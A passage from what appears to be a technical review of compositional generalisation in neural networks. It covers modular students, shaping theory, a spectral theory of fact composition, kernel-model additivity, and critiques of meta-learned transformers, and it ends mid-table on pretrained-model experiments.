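| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
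| One module handles two rules, two handle one each, and one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The student with assigned modules usually performed best, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular student beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic student sometimes did better. Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew. Making the decision from the code alone helped somewhat but solved neither problem, even though the code always indicated the correct rule.

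The modular students could have represented the ideal assignment, so their failure to reach it came from training. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each student, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. They also used fresh data at every step, so they could not test whether modules reduce the amount of data a student needs. They tested the students under new conditions by using larger inputs and longer sequences, but did not hold out particular combinations of rules.

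### Pushing networks towards modules

Later researchers have looked for ways to make modules specialise without assigning them by hand. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. The groups came to respond to different classes of input, and the network stayed nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. Methods that only concentrated the connections within each group lowered accuracy and did not give the groups meaningful roles.

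Other studies start with an ordinary network and try to make modules form inside it. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, planted four independent functions, each mapping one input number to one output number. A network could solve this task with a separate channel for each function, but networks given standard training mixed the four inputs in their early layers and separated them later. There are many more solutions of this kind than modular ones.

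Adding noise of constant size to the hidden units did not change this. In theory, such noise acts like a penalty on large weights, and in a network with one hidden layer this penalty is no higher for mixed signals than for separate ones. When the noise instead grew with a unit's activity, four separate channels appeared. Qian and colleagues got a similar effect without noise by penalising units that are both highly active and strongly connected to the next layer.

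This method still needs the data that Boopathy and colleagues wanted to avoid. The number of examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, so finding the modules took as much data as they were supposed to save. Networks that started out modular, however, learned new tasks of this type from less data and generalised well beyond the range of their training inputs.

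*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) used a penalty that favours sparse networks, in which few connections are active. Small subnetworks formed for particular tasks, mostly in the deeper layers, while the earlier layers remained shared. The researchers could reconnect these subnetworks to rebuild a composite computation without retraining. The network had already learned that computation, so this does not show that it could handle a combination held out of training.

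### Using modules as the teacher does

A student with the right number of modules can still differ from its teacher in what each module receives and when it is active. In the best-performing students, the researchers had usually fixed at least one of these in advance. Jarvis and colleagues chose each module's inputs and outputs, and Mittal and colleagues assigned the rules. Boopathy and colleagues' method found the directions itself, but they designed its similarity measure for the task. The design of the hypernetworks that outperformed ANIL and MAML helped them in a similar way. Comparisons between modular and ordinary students therefore partly measure how much the researchers knew about the teacher, and they would know much less with natural data.

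A student's wiring does not show whether it uses its modules as intended. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to divide their work between two groups of neurons. In 10 of 20 runs, the groups behaved differently but the connections showed no clear modular structure. In one of these runs, one group did almost all the work and the other was nearly inactive, which satisfied the training objective without dividing the task.

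The opposite mistake is to miss modules that exist. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a network may keep its tasks apart in different combinations of neurons even though each neuron responds to several tasks, so a search for specialised neurons would find nothing. The study tests its proposed modules by removing them from the network and measuring what changes. A planted teacher allows a stricter test, because removing the student's version of a module should disrupt every task that uses it, including held-out combinations, and leave the other tasks intact.

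## When new combinations become solvable during training

Most of the experiments so far test students at the end of training. Two theories describe mathematically how students learn to solve new combinations during training. One gives the time a student needs to learn a blend of skills, with and without practising each skill first. The other predicts when a network that has learned separate facts can combine them. Both concern very simple networks, because researchers can calculate how such networks change throughout training.

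### Skills learned from one reward per episode

Animal trainers often teach the parts of a complex task before the whole, a practice called shaping. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, built a teacher-student model of it. The modules are K skills, each with a perceptron teacher that answers +1 or −1 to a list of N random numbers. The student has its own perceptron for each skill. In each episode it makes T choices, and it receives a reward at the end only if all of them match the teacher's. After a rewarded episode, the weights W_k for skill k change by

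(η/√N) · (1/T) · Σ y_t x_t

where x_t is the input at step t, y_t is the student's choice and η is the learning rate. After any other episode, the weights stay the same. Because every choice in a rewarded episode agrees with the teacher, the update moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

The rule comes from *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which relates it to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes choices more likely if a reward followed them.

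A composite task uses all the skills at once. Each skill has its own input, and the teacher blends the results using context weights V\*, which set how much each skill counts:

teacher's choice = sign( V₁\* W₁\*·x₁ + … + V_K\* W_K\*·x_K )

The student learns its own context weights V along with the skills, again only after fully correct episodes. The update for W_k also multiplies each input by V_k, so skills with larger context weights change faster.

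Suppose the teacher's context weights for two skills are 0.97 and 0.26, while the student's start at 0.26 and 0.97. If the skills give 2 and −2 for some input, the teacher's total is 1.42 and the student's is −1.42, so the student chooses wrongly even if it has mastered both skills.

### Following a few averages instead of every weight

With 1,000 inputs and two skills, the student has 2,000 skill weights. Lee and colleagues don't need to follow them individually. As in Saad and Solla's work on committee machines, the randomness of single episodes averages out when N is large, and a few overlaps describe the student. Here each skill k has its own overlap, R_k = W_k·W_k\*/N. If all the weight vectors have a standard length, the chance that a single composite choice is right is

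P = 1 − (1/π) arccos( V₁V₁\*R₁ + … + V_KV_K\*R_K )

This is 1/2 for a student that has learned nothing. In the example with reversed context weights, it is about 2/3 once the student has learned both skills.

When the student practises one skill by itself, its overlap with the teacher at first grows at the rate

dR/dz ≈ (η/√(2π)) · (1/2 + R/π)^(T−1)

where z is the number of episodes divided by N. The bracket is roughly the chance that a choice is right, and the exponent appears because the other T − 1 choices in the episode must also be right before anything changes. With eight choices per episode, learning starts at 1/128 of the speed it would have with one. As R grows, rewards become more frequent and learning accelerates, so the learning curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

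### Learning time with and without practice

According to this equation, the time needed to learn one skill is proportional to

2^(T−2) / (η(T−2))

Going from eight to 12 choices per episode makes it 9.6 times as long. If the student first practises each of K skills to a high level and then starts the composite task, the total time is of the order

K · 2^(T−2) + P₀^(2−T)

where P₀ is the chance of a correct composite choice when the second stage begins. The first term grows in proportion to the number of skills. The second covers mainly the adjustment of the context weights, and it depends on the number of skills only through P₀. With eight choices and P₀ = 2/3, the terms are 128 and 11 for two skills, or 256 and 11 for four. The formula leaves out constants, so these numbers are not episode counts, but simulations also showed that practising the skills takes most of the time. A student that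 has mastered the skills can therefore learn another blend of them fairly quickly.

For a student that starts directly on the composite task, Lee and colleagues derive a formula only for two skills. The time is that for a single skill multiplied by

1 / [ (V₁V₁\*)² + (V₂V₂\*)² ]

where V₁ and V₂ are the student's starting context weights. In the example, both products are 0.25, so learning takes eight times as long as learning one skill. Practising the two skills one after the other takes only twice as long as learning one, plus the second stage. The factor would be 16 if each skill had to improve without help from the other. But progress on either skill makes fully correct episodes more common, which speeds up both.

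If the student instead starts with the right context weights and both skills count equally, the factor falls to two, and practising the skills separately saves almost no time. Most of the advantage in this formula therefore comes from learning the skills before wrong context weights slow that learning. In simulations, the advantage increased with longer episodes and worse starting context weights, and the pattern was similar with four skills. There is no formula for how the time grows with the number of skills when the student skips the separate practice.

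Separate practice also protected the student against noise in the context updates. When Lee and colleagues added strong noise to these updates but little to the skill updates, only the student that had practised the skills learned the composite task reliably. Both students failed when the noise in the skill updates was strong.

The exact equations require perceptrons with many random inputs, but the exponential growth with T arises simply because any student that begins by guessing between two options gets all T choices right only once in 2^T episodes. The growth in proportion to K depends on the perceptrons and inputs being separate, which prevents practice on one skill from helping or harming another. The model also leaves out the effect of the student's choices on later inputs, which is an important part of ordinary reinforcement learning.

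The student is trained on every combination it has to perform, so the theory describes how much training a new combination requires, not performance on held-out combinations. It also covers only weighted sums of skills. Lee and colleagues leave tasks that require skills in sequence to future work.

### Practising the parts in other networks

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found an even larger benefit in ReLU networks trained on correct answers instead of rewards. Each of the four skills was to tell whether a different set of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones (its parity), and the composite task was to find the parity of all 16 bits.

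When 40 networks with two hidden layers trained on the skills and the composite task together, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, even though only a fifth of their examples were composite. None of 40 learned it when they trained on the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learns the four small parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to discover a 16-bit parity directly. They describe the task as fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that language models follow a similar order, learning a task no later than the tasks built on it.

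Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove that practising shorter pieces of a multi-step task can help greatly when training checks only the final answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps correctly in about 35% of attempts, but 100 steps in only about one in 38,000, so training directly on the long task would almost never produce a success to learn from. With their method, the model needs a reasonable chance of success only on short blocks, which it learns to join into longer ones. The proof assumes that the same deterministic rule applies at every step and that the current state contains all the information required for the next step.

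Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested how the order of training affects a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They invented biographies and planted two skills, both of which the composite questions needed: recalling facts from training and using facts given in the prompt. Training on the separate skills alone gave 28% accuracy on new sequences of familiar relations, such as the job of someone's spouse. Reinforcement learning on composite questions then produced large gains, but only models that had first learned both skills generalised well at every level of difficulty.

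Direct training on worked answers to composite questions reached 76% on the same new sequences, so it taught the model to recombine familiar relations. The model failed mainly on questions with relations it had never practised, where it scored 18%. Learning the skills first also helped most clearly on those questions.

### Facts that obey an additive law

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, calculates when a network can answer questions that were never in its training data. Each training fact links two entities by a relation. For example, a –x→ b means that relation x leads from a to b. The network learns a position for each entity and a displacement for each relation, both as lists of 16 numbers, and training reduces the squared size of

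(position of a) + (displacement of x) − (position of b)

The planted law is that relation z equals x followed by y, so z's displacement should be x + y. The network sees some z facts and has to work out the others. Rydel also pulls a few entities towards fixed positions, called anchors, because otherwise the whole map could slide without changing any error.

A one-dimensional example shows how facts can fail to determine the law. The true displacements are x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5. Entities a, b, c, d and g have anchors at 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, respectively. The network learns the first five facts below and later receives the sixth, which is the linking fact.

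| Fact | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a –x→ b | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b –y→ c | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d –x→ e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e –y→ f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g –z→ h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linking fact: a –z→ c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

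These rows form the evidence matrix A. Multiplying a row by the learned positions and displacements gives the error on the corresponding fact. Each anchor adds a row with a single 1.

The first five facts and the anchors determine x, y and every position except that of h. The network can fit all five facts with z = 5 and h at 25, or with z = 2 and h at 22. Starting from d, z leads to 15, the position of f, in the first case and to 12, the position of e, in the second. More training on the same facts cannot determine which is right, but adding the linking fact does, because a is at 0 and c is at 5, so z must be 5. This also corrects the answer for d, although d is not part of the linking fact.

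### Testing whether the facts determine the law

The facts determine the law if and only if its coefficients (1 for x, 1 for y and −1 for z) can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the rows of A. In the example, the first row plus the second minus the linking fact gives x + y − z, and all the entities cancel. Without the linking fact this is impossible, because the only other row with z also contains h, which appears in no other row and so cannot cancel.

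To apply the test to larger sets of facts, Rydel calculates the matrix H = AᵀA/n, where n is the number of rows. The eigenvectors of H, called modes, are combinations of positions and displacements. A positive eigenvalue means that the evidence constrains the mode, and an eigenvalue of zero means that it does not. If ℓ is the list of the law's coefficients and Q₊ contains the modes with positive eigenvalues, the test is

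ℓ = Q₊Q₊ᵀℓ

The right-hand side keeps only the part of the law that the evidence constrains. The ambiguity is the size of the missing part divided by the size of ℓ. In the example, z and h can rise together without affecting any error, and the ambiguity is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Adding the linking fact reduces it to zero. The test has the same purpose for facts as connected support has for modules added together in a teacher's weights.

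### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

Even if the facts determine a law, the network needs time to learn it. In a network that stores its positions and displacements directly, the error along a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks over t passes through the data in proportion to

exp(−ηnλt)

where η is the learning rate. If a mode takes 69 passes to halve its error, one with three times the eigenvalue takes 23. Presenting a fact more often adds copies of its row to A, which strengthens the modes it constrains. A mode with an eigenvalue of zero keeps its starting error forever.

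The error in a law is a sum of these shrinking terms, so a law that depends mostly on weakly constrained modes takes longer to learn. The error doesn't always fall steadily, because terms with opposite signs can shrink at different speeds. Rydel cites *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) for similar temporary reversals.

Rydel also studies networks that store the positions and displacements as the product of two or three matrices. These are deep linear networks, like those in *On the specialization of neural modules*. The modes affect one another in these networks, so Rydel solves the averaged training equations numerically.

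### Predicted and observed timing

Rydel generated 200 artificial worlds for each network depth. In the first experiment, every network learned 16 laws, which differed in how many facts supported them and how often those facts appeared. In the second experiment, the facts left a law undetermined, with an ambiguity of 0.258, until Rydel added one linking fact. A copy of each network continued training without that fact.

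| Result | One matrix | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 laws: median passes until solved, fastest to slowest law | 4,000–21,438 | 1,025–2,062 | 1,125–1,400 |
| 16 laws: predictions within 25 passes of the observed time | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Held-out accuracy 2,000 passes after adding the linking fact | 77.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Held-out accuracy at the same point without it | 10.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
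| Median passes from the linking fact to 90% accuracy | 1,850 | 160 | 60 |

Every network that received the linking fact eventually reached at least 90% accuracy, so the 77.4% is not a ceiling. Without that fact, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point over the 2,000 passes. The time to 90% accuracy matched the predictions closely, with a median error of zero passes for networks with one matrix and ten for the deeper networks.

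The predictions started from each network's initial weights and used the full list of facts. Their accuracy shows that the averaged equations describe training well and that the random order of the facts hardly matters. Someone who knew the facts but not the initial weights might not be able to predict the timing as precisely. Rydel chose the 16 laws to have different learning times, so the fivefold range for the simplest network may not be typical.

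A network may fail on held-out combinations because it needs more training or because its training data doesn't determine the answer. Accuracy alone can't be used to tell which reason applies, but in these experiments a researcher can check before training starts whether the data determines the answer.

### Joining two separate maps

In a third experiment, the networks learned two grids of nine entities each, with the same relations but no fact connecting them. The second grid had no anchors, so its position relative to the first was undetermined. Adding one linking fact fixed that position and determined the answers to 80 other questions across the grids. Before the link was added, the networks answered at most one of these correctly on average. After another 30,000 passes with the link, the average was 77.8 with one matrix, 79.9 with two and 80.0 with three. Without the link, the average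 stayed below one.

Many networks temporarily got old facts wrong in the process. At least one of the 24 original x and y facts failed in 162, 170 and 136 of the 200 worlds at the three depths, and all but one of these networks recovered by the end of training. The temporary errors probably occur because the updates for the linking fact directly move only the two entities it mentions and their shared relation, so training on the other facts has to move the rest of the grid into place.

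Psychologists had already observed the effect of linking information in people and animals. In *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and neural networks*, Nelli, Braun and colleagues taught people two separate orderings of new objects, then showed them how the orderings connected. In brain scans, the neural patterns for the objects rearranged rapidly after very little exposure. Rydel's networks, by contrast, saw the linking fact again on every pass and typically needed between 2,250 and 24,082 passes to answer 90% of the questions across the grids.

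Monkeys can also merge two learned lists after training on one pair that connects them. Without that pair, according to *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, they seem to compare items by their rank within each list, so they prefer the second item of one list to the fourth of the other. A learner can therefore answer consistently even when its evidence does not determine the answer. If a test's correct answers happened to match the learner's habit, it would appear to have inferred how the lists connect.

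Linking also occurs outside linear networks. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* reports that networks able to modify their own connections joined two four-item lists after four trials with the connecting pair. But Rydel's timing formulas apply only to linear networks, and Rydel did not test nonlinear ones.

The test for whether the facts determine a law applies at any network depth, but it requires each fact to be a linear equation in the stored positions and displacements. A relation such as "is the mother of" may not act as the same displacement for every person. Rydel's networks were also built to follow one relation after another by addition, so they only had to learn that z equals x plus y. A network without this design would also have to learn how to combine relations.

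## Getting new combinations right without having found the parts

Rydel designed networks to answer new questions by addition, but other networks can end up adding without being designed to. If addition happens to solve the teacher's task, a student may get held-out combinations right without having learned the teacher's rule. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) worked out when this happens, using students that cannot learn new internal features.

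### Fixed features and a trained readout

Their student is a kernel model. It turns each input into a long list of numbers, its features, by a procedure that never changes, such as a network with random hidden weights. Training adjusts only the readout, which is the set of weights that combine the features into an answer. The answer to a new input x is then a weighted sum over the training examples:

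answer = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_nK(x, x_n)

where K measures how similar the features of two inputs are, and training sets the weights a₁ to a_n.

Suppose the inputs are coloured shapes, and the teacher's output is the sum of a hidden value for the shape and a hidden value for the colour. A circle is worth 1, a square 3, red 10 and blue 20. The student trains on a red circle (11), a red square (13) and a blue circle (21). The teacher's answer for the held-out blue square is 23, and a student that learns a separate contribution for each shape and colour will get it right, because 13 + 21 − 11 = 23.

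Now suppose the teacher assigns each shape and each colour to one of two hidden types. It answers 1 if the shape and the colour have the same type, and −1 if they don't.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1 (test only) | −1 | −1 (test only) |
| Square | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | −1 | −1 (test only) | 1 | 1 (test only) |

A person could work out the missing answers, because triangles behave like circles with red and blue and so should do the same with green and yellow. But a model that adds a separate contribution for each shape and each colour cannot give all four answers. Its outputs for the green triangle and the yellow star must have the same total as its outputs for the yellow triangle and the green star, because both totals contain the same two shapes and two colours. The teacher's totals are 2 and −2. A kernel model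 whose features treat all shapes alike and all colours alike outputs 0 for all four.

### The theorem

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that kernel models are limited to addition of this kind under three assumptions:

- Every input consists of components, such as a shape and a colour, and each component comes from a finite list.
- The similarity between two inputs depends only on which components they share. Red is therefore no closer to orange than to blue.
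- The features are fixed, and gradient descent trains the readout from zero.

They assume nothing about the teacher's rule. Random networks with extremely wide layers preserve the second property, so the theorem holds for them whatever their depth or activation function.

Under these assumptions the student is "conjunction-wise additive". It has one number for each component and each combination of components that appeared in training, and its answer is the sum of the numbers that apply to the input. For a red circle from the training set, it adds the numbers for red, for circle and for the pair. The number for the pair lets it memorise any answer. It has no such number for a blue square it has never seen, so it can only add the numbers for blue and for square.

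The proof regroups the weighted sum above. The similarity between two coloured shapes splits into a part for sharing a shape, a part for sharing a colour and an extra part for sharing both. Collecting these parts over all training examples gives one number for each shape, each colour and each pair. The number for an unseen pair is zero because no training example shares both its shape and its colour.

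With three or more components, the stored pairs can make a student look more capable than it is. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, each input has a context and two features. The first feature determines the correct category in context 1, and the second does in context 2. The held-out inputs contain new pairs of features, but the student has seen every feature in both contexts. It can therefore store a value for each feature in each context, which indicates the right category if the feature matters in that context and is zero otherwise. Adding these values gives the right answer for every held-out input, even though the student doesn't represent the general rule that the context selects a feature.

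Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a variant that would expose the difference. Each context has two interchangeable cues, and some features appear with only one of them in training. A student that had learned that the cues mean the same thing could respond correctly when those features appear with the other cue, but a kernel model could not, because it has no learned value for that pairing.

### Memorisation leak

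Even if addition can solve a task, training may produce the wrong numbers. Gradient descent converges to the readout with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training data. This readout spreads each answer over all the features, including those specific to a single combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting error a memorisation leak.

In one example, the teacher adds two hidden values between −4 and 4, and every training pair includes a component worth 0. Each component accounts for a share S of the representation, and the pair accounts for the remaining 1 − 2S. If S is 0.4, the pair's share is 0.2. For the training pair 0 and 3, the second component and the pair split the output in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the component contributes 2 instead of 3. For the new pair 3 and 4, the student outputs about 4.7 instead of 7.

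More generally, if p of the hidden values appear in training with every possible partner, and both these values and the full set average zero, the student multiplies the correct answer for a new pair by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

When S is 0.4, m rises from 0.67 for p = 1 to 0.89 for p = 4. As long as the pair has any share of the representation, m stays below 1. A test that checked only the sign of the answers would miss this error. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports a related effect in image-generating networks, which superpose memorised training patterns when they have to produce a new combination.

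### Shortcut bias

The other failure, shortcut bias, occurs when one component predicts most of the training answers by itself. In the context task, each feature has six possible values, three for each category. The hardest version holds out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. In the remaining 54 inputs, context 1 goes with category 1 two-thirds of the time, and context 2 goes with category 2 just as often. A student can therefore get two-thirds of the training set right from the context alone and memorise the rest. It will then get every held-out input wrong, because in those inputs each context always goes with the other category.

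Each kernel model scored either 0% or 100% on the held-out inputs. In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its features represented pairs of components strongly relative to single components. Whether they did depended on the depth and activation function of the random network. When Lippl and Stachenfeld held out only four of the nine feature pairs, the context predicted 9/16 of the training answers, and many more models succeeded. Two students can therefore differ by 100 percentage points in held-out accuracy even though neither has learned any features.

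### The same errors in trained networks

Ordinary networks change their features during training, so the theorem does not cover them. To see whether they behave similarly, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a convolutional network on pairs and triples of handwritten digits. They also trained a residual network and a vision transformer on small colour photographs. Each component was a random image from one category. The convolutional network had 20,000 or 30,000 training examples, depending on the task, and the other two had 40,000.

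On the context task, a conjunction-wise sum generally explained more than 95% of the variance in the convolutional network's average answers. All three networks did better than chance on the easier versions of this task and worse than chance on the hardest, as expected from the shortcut. On the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. The exact formula for m did not fit the convolutional network, whose features changed substantially during training.

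Only a task that addition cannot solve separated students that learn features from those that don't. For this task, Lippl and Stachenfeld used "transitive equivalence", which has the same structure as the table of shapes and colours. ReLU networks that started with large weights, and so barely changed their features, learned the training pairs but failed on new ones. Networks that started with tiny weights got both the training pairs and the new ones right. Their hidden units had learned identical weights for items of the same type, so they had found the hidden types. But on the addition and context tasks, networks with the same tiny starting weights behaved additively. A student that can discover a teacher's parts may therefore not do so if it can solve the task without them.

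Addition can also look like reasoning about order. Given that A beats B, B beats C and so on, a kernel model gives each item a score and compares the scores, which yields correct answers for new pairs. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, added an exception to a chain of nine items by making the sixth beat the fourth. This creates a loop that no set of scores can represent. The model has to memorise part of the loop, which distorts the scores of other items. With unsuitable features or a strong penalty on large weights, it ranks the seventh item above the third. Language models made the same mistake when Cheng and Lippl trained only the models' final layer under a strong penalty.

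### Students that practise learning new grammars

One response to these limits is to train a student to recombine parts. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with a different hidden grammar as its teacher. In every grammar, four invented words stand for colours and three for functions, such as "repeat the preceding colour three times". The student receives 14 worked examples and has to translate new instructions without changing its weights. On new grammars, 82.4% of its sampled answers were correct, compared with 80.7% for people. In the best run, it made no errors when it always gave its most likely answer. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

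In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) disputed this conclusion. They retrained the transformer, which scored 95.2% on 2,000 instructions from 200 new grammars. But these grammars were new mainly in their vocabulary. In 178 of them, the three functions followed a set of patterns that had occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar patterns in new ways, and only one contained an unfamiliar pattern.

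The researchers then varied one property at a time. As instructions grew from two words to eight, the longest in training, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and at nine words it was 16.3%. On functions that paired two familiar halves of a rule in a new way, accuracy was 95%, almost the same as for familiar rules. But it was at most 45% when a function word stood in an unfamiliar position, took three arguments or ignored one of its arguments, although the worked examples demonstrated these rules just as often. In some of these cases, the transformer could not reliably reproduce the worked examples themselves.

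The most informative test used instructions within the range of training. One function, f, swaps what stands on either side of it, and another, g, keeps the order. If f takes precedence in the grammar, "red f blue g green f yellow" means yellow, blue, green, red. The transformer reproduced all the worked examples, and those examples were enough to determine what such instructions mean. Willkomm and colleagues also tested the inner expression on its own, and the outer step with the inner answer already filled in.

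| Instruction | Both parts right when asked separately | Whole instruction right |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, f (f takes precedence) | 98.8% | 0% |
| g, f, g (g takes precedence) | 100% | 2.6% |

For the first kind of instruction, 80.5% of answers matched what would be correct if all three functions were f (yellow, green, blue, red in the example). A version of the network that Lake and Baroni released showed the same pattern.

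Willkomm and colleagues call this behaviour recombination without composition. The network can put new words into familiar structures and join familiar halves of rules, but it does not reliably apply one demonstrated rule to the result of another. They did not look for a grammar inside the network, and they note that even perfect answers could not prove it had one.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found similar gaps in the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They wrote 100 random instructions for the grammar used in the original human experiment and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had seen only in isolation meant green, but 16% when that word meant yellow. The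 network had trained on functions that repeat a colour two to eight times, and it failed to learn functions that repeat a colour once or nine times. A new network trained without rules whose outputs had length four could not reliably handle them.

### What defenders can reply

Lake and Baroni had said that their method works only if a new episode resembles those in training, and reported complete failure on SCAN's test of longer outputs. They therefore expected the failures on nine-word instructions and unfamiliar kinds of rule. The f, g, f result is harder to dismiss, because the rules and lengths were within the training range. Still, 76.5% of the training instructions used at most one function, so the network had little practice with three.

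Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks often fail at skills that their training neither rewards nor lets them practise. On this view, the remedy is more varied training. Willkomm and colleagues respond that practice on f, g, f would make one more structure familiar without teaching the network to derive new ones. They accept that broader training may extend the range of structures such networks can handle, and propose their tests to find out whether this failure would remain or shift to other structures. Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks recombine better after training on more tasks, which gives defenders of varied training some grounds for optimism.

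Defenders can also say that the goal was human-like performance, not perfection. People got about a fifth of the original answers wrong, and Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how people would do on the new tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They add that matching human behaviour would not settle the matter, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) sets a more practical standard, under which a training method that reliably produced successful networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single successful network would not.

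### Controls for future experiments

A simple control is a fixed-feature baseline, a second student trained on the same tasks with its hidden weights frozen at random values. If it does as well as the main student on the held-out combinations, the test cannot show that the main student learned the teacher's parts. Kernel models can score 0% or 100% depending on their design, so researchers should try several depths and activation functions for the baseline. They can also measure how much of the main student's behaviour a conjunction-wise sum explains, as Lippl and Stachenfeld did.

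The task should be one that no additive rule solves. The earlier teacher with modules A, B and C doesn't qualify, because its answer for B with C is its answer for B plus its answer for C (6 + 3 = 9). A hyperteacher with ReLU units is better because its answers don't generally add up this way. To check this when inputs have two components, a researcher can hold out a block of four combinations and compare the two diagonal totals, as with the triangles and stars. With more components, the check also has to allow for every smaller combination that appeared in training. A student that passes must have done more than add, but only examining its hidden units can show whether it found the teacher's parts.

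Researchers should also test combinations of more parts than the student saw together in training, and test each step separately to make sure the student can do it. They should keep the answers within the range of lengths used in training. When the correct answer was longer than eight symbols, Willkomm and colleagues' transformer stopped after the eighth with a probability of at least 98%. If a test had added more functions and lengthened the answers at the same time, researchers could have mistaken this stopping for an inability to compose.

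## Tests of composition in pretrained language and image models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from small students trained from scratch. Whether a result also applies to a large model pretrained on vast amounts of text or images depends on the kind of result.

### Which results should carry over

Redhardt and colleagues' argument about two teachers that produce the same training data does not depend on the student's design, so it should hold for models of any size. But for a pretrained model, the relevant data are everything it has trained on. If two groups of skills never appear together in the examples used to fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller dataset), the pretraining text may still have linked them. Pretraining may also have made the model favour ordinary rules over odd ones, which could lead it to the right teacher. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee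 that the model will succeed, but does not imply that it will fail.

Proofs that some network can succeed apply to pretrained models in a more limited way. A compact perceptron can imitate a hyperteacher, and transformers contain perceptron layers, so a large model that fails on this kind of task probably has enough neurons. However, the proof covers only teachers built by adding weight matrices, and it does not show whether training finds the solution.

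The results least likely to carry over to large models are measured thresholds and rates, such as the number of training tasks a student needs to reach an R² of 0.95 or the size at which hypernetworks start to do worse. These numbers changed even between small experiments, where a transformer needed fewer training tasks than a perceptron. It is reasonable to guess that an effect will have the same direction in large models, for example that seeing more combinations will help, but researchers still have to test this.

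### Training programs that need both steps

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, built tasks with a known number of planted steps for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models. Their teacher is arc-dsl, a small programming language, from which they used 119 operations on grids of numbers and related values. The model receives three pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output and also works on unseen grids. Before fine-tuning, the models could not do these tasks at all.

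In a two-step program, one operation is applied to the output of another. Some of these programs are reducible to a single operation. For example, mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Other programs need two steps in general, but one step is enough to fit the three pairs shown. If all the grids shown are symmetrical, mirroring changes nothing, so "mirror, then recolour" gives the same result as "recolour". A model can fit such examples without combining operations, much as kernel models could rely on a shortcut.

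Ma and Anand removed reducible programs by comparing each candidate with 587 one-step programs on 29 varied grids. They then chose the three pairs in each prompt to rule out as many one-step explanations as possible. Each model trained on 450 one-step examples and 100 two-step ones. Its score is the share of 500 new two-step tasks that it solved in at least one of 64 attempts. The model with 8 billion parameters had these scores:

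| Two-step training programs | Pairs chosen to rule out shortcuts | Pairs chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Need two steps | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Can be shortened to one | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The best score leaves out one of seven runs, in which training failed. With that run included, the average is 16.4%.

The pattern was the same at all three sizes that Ma and Anand tested, measured in billions of parameters (B):

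| Training examples | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
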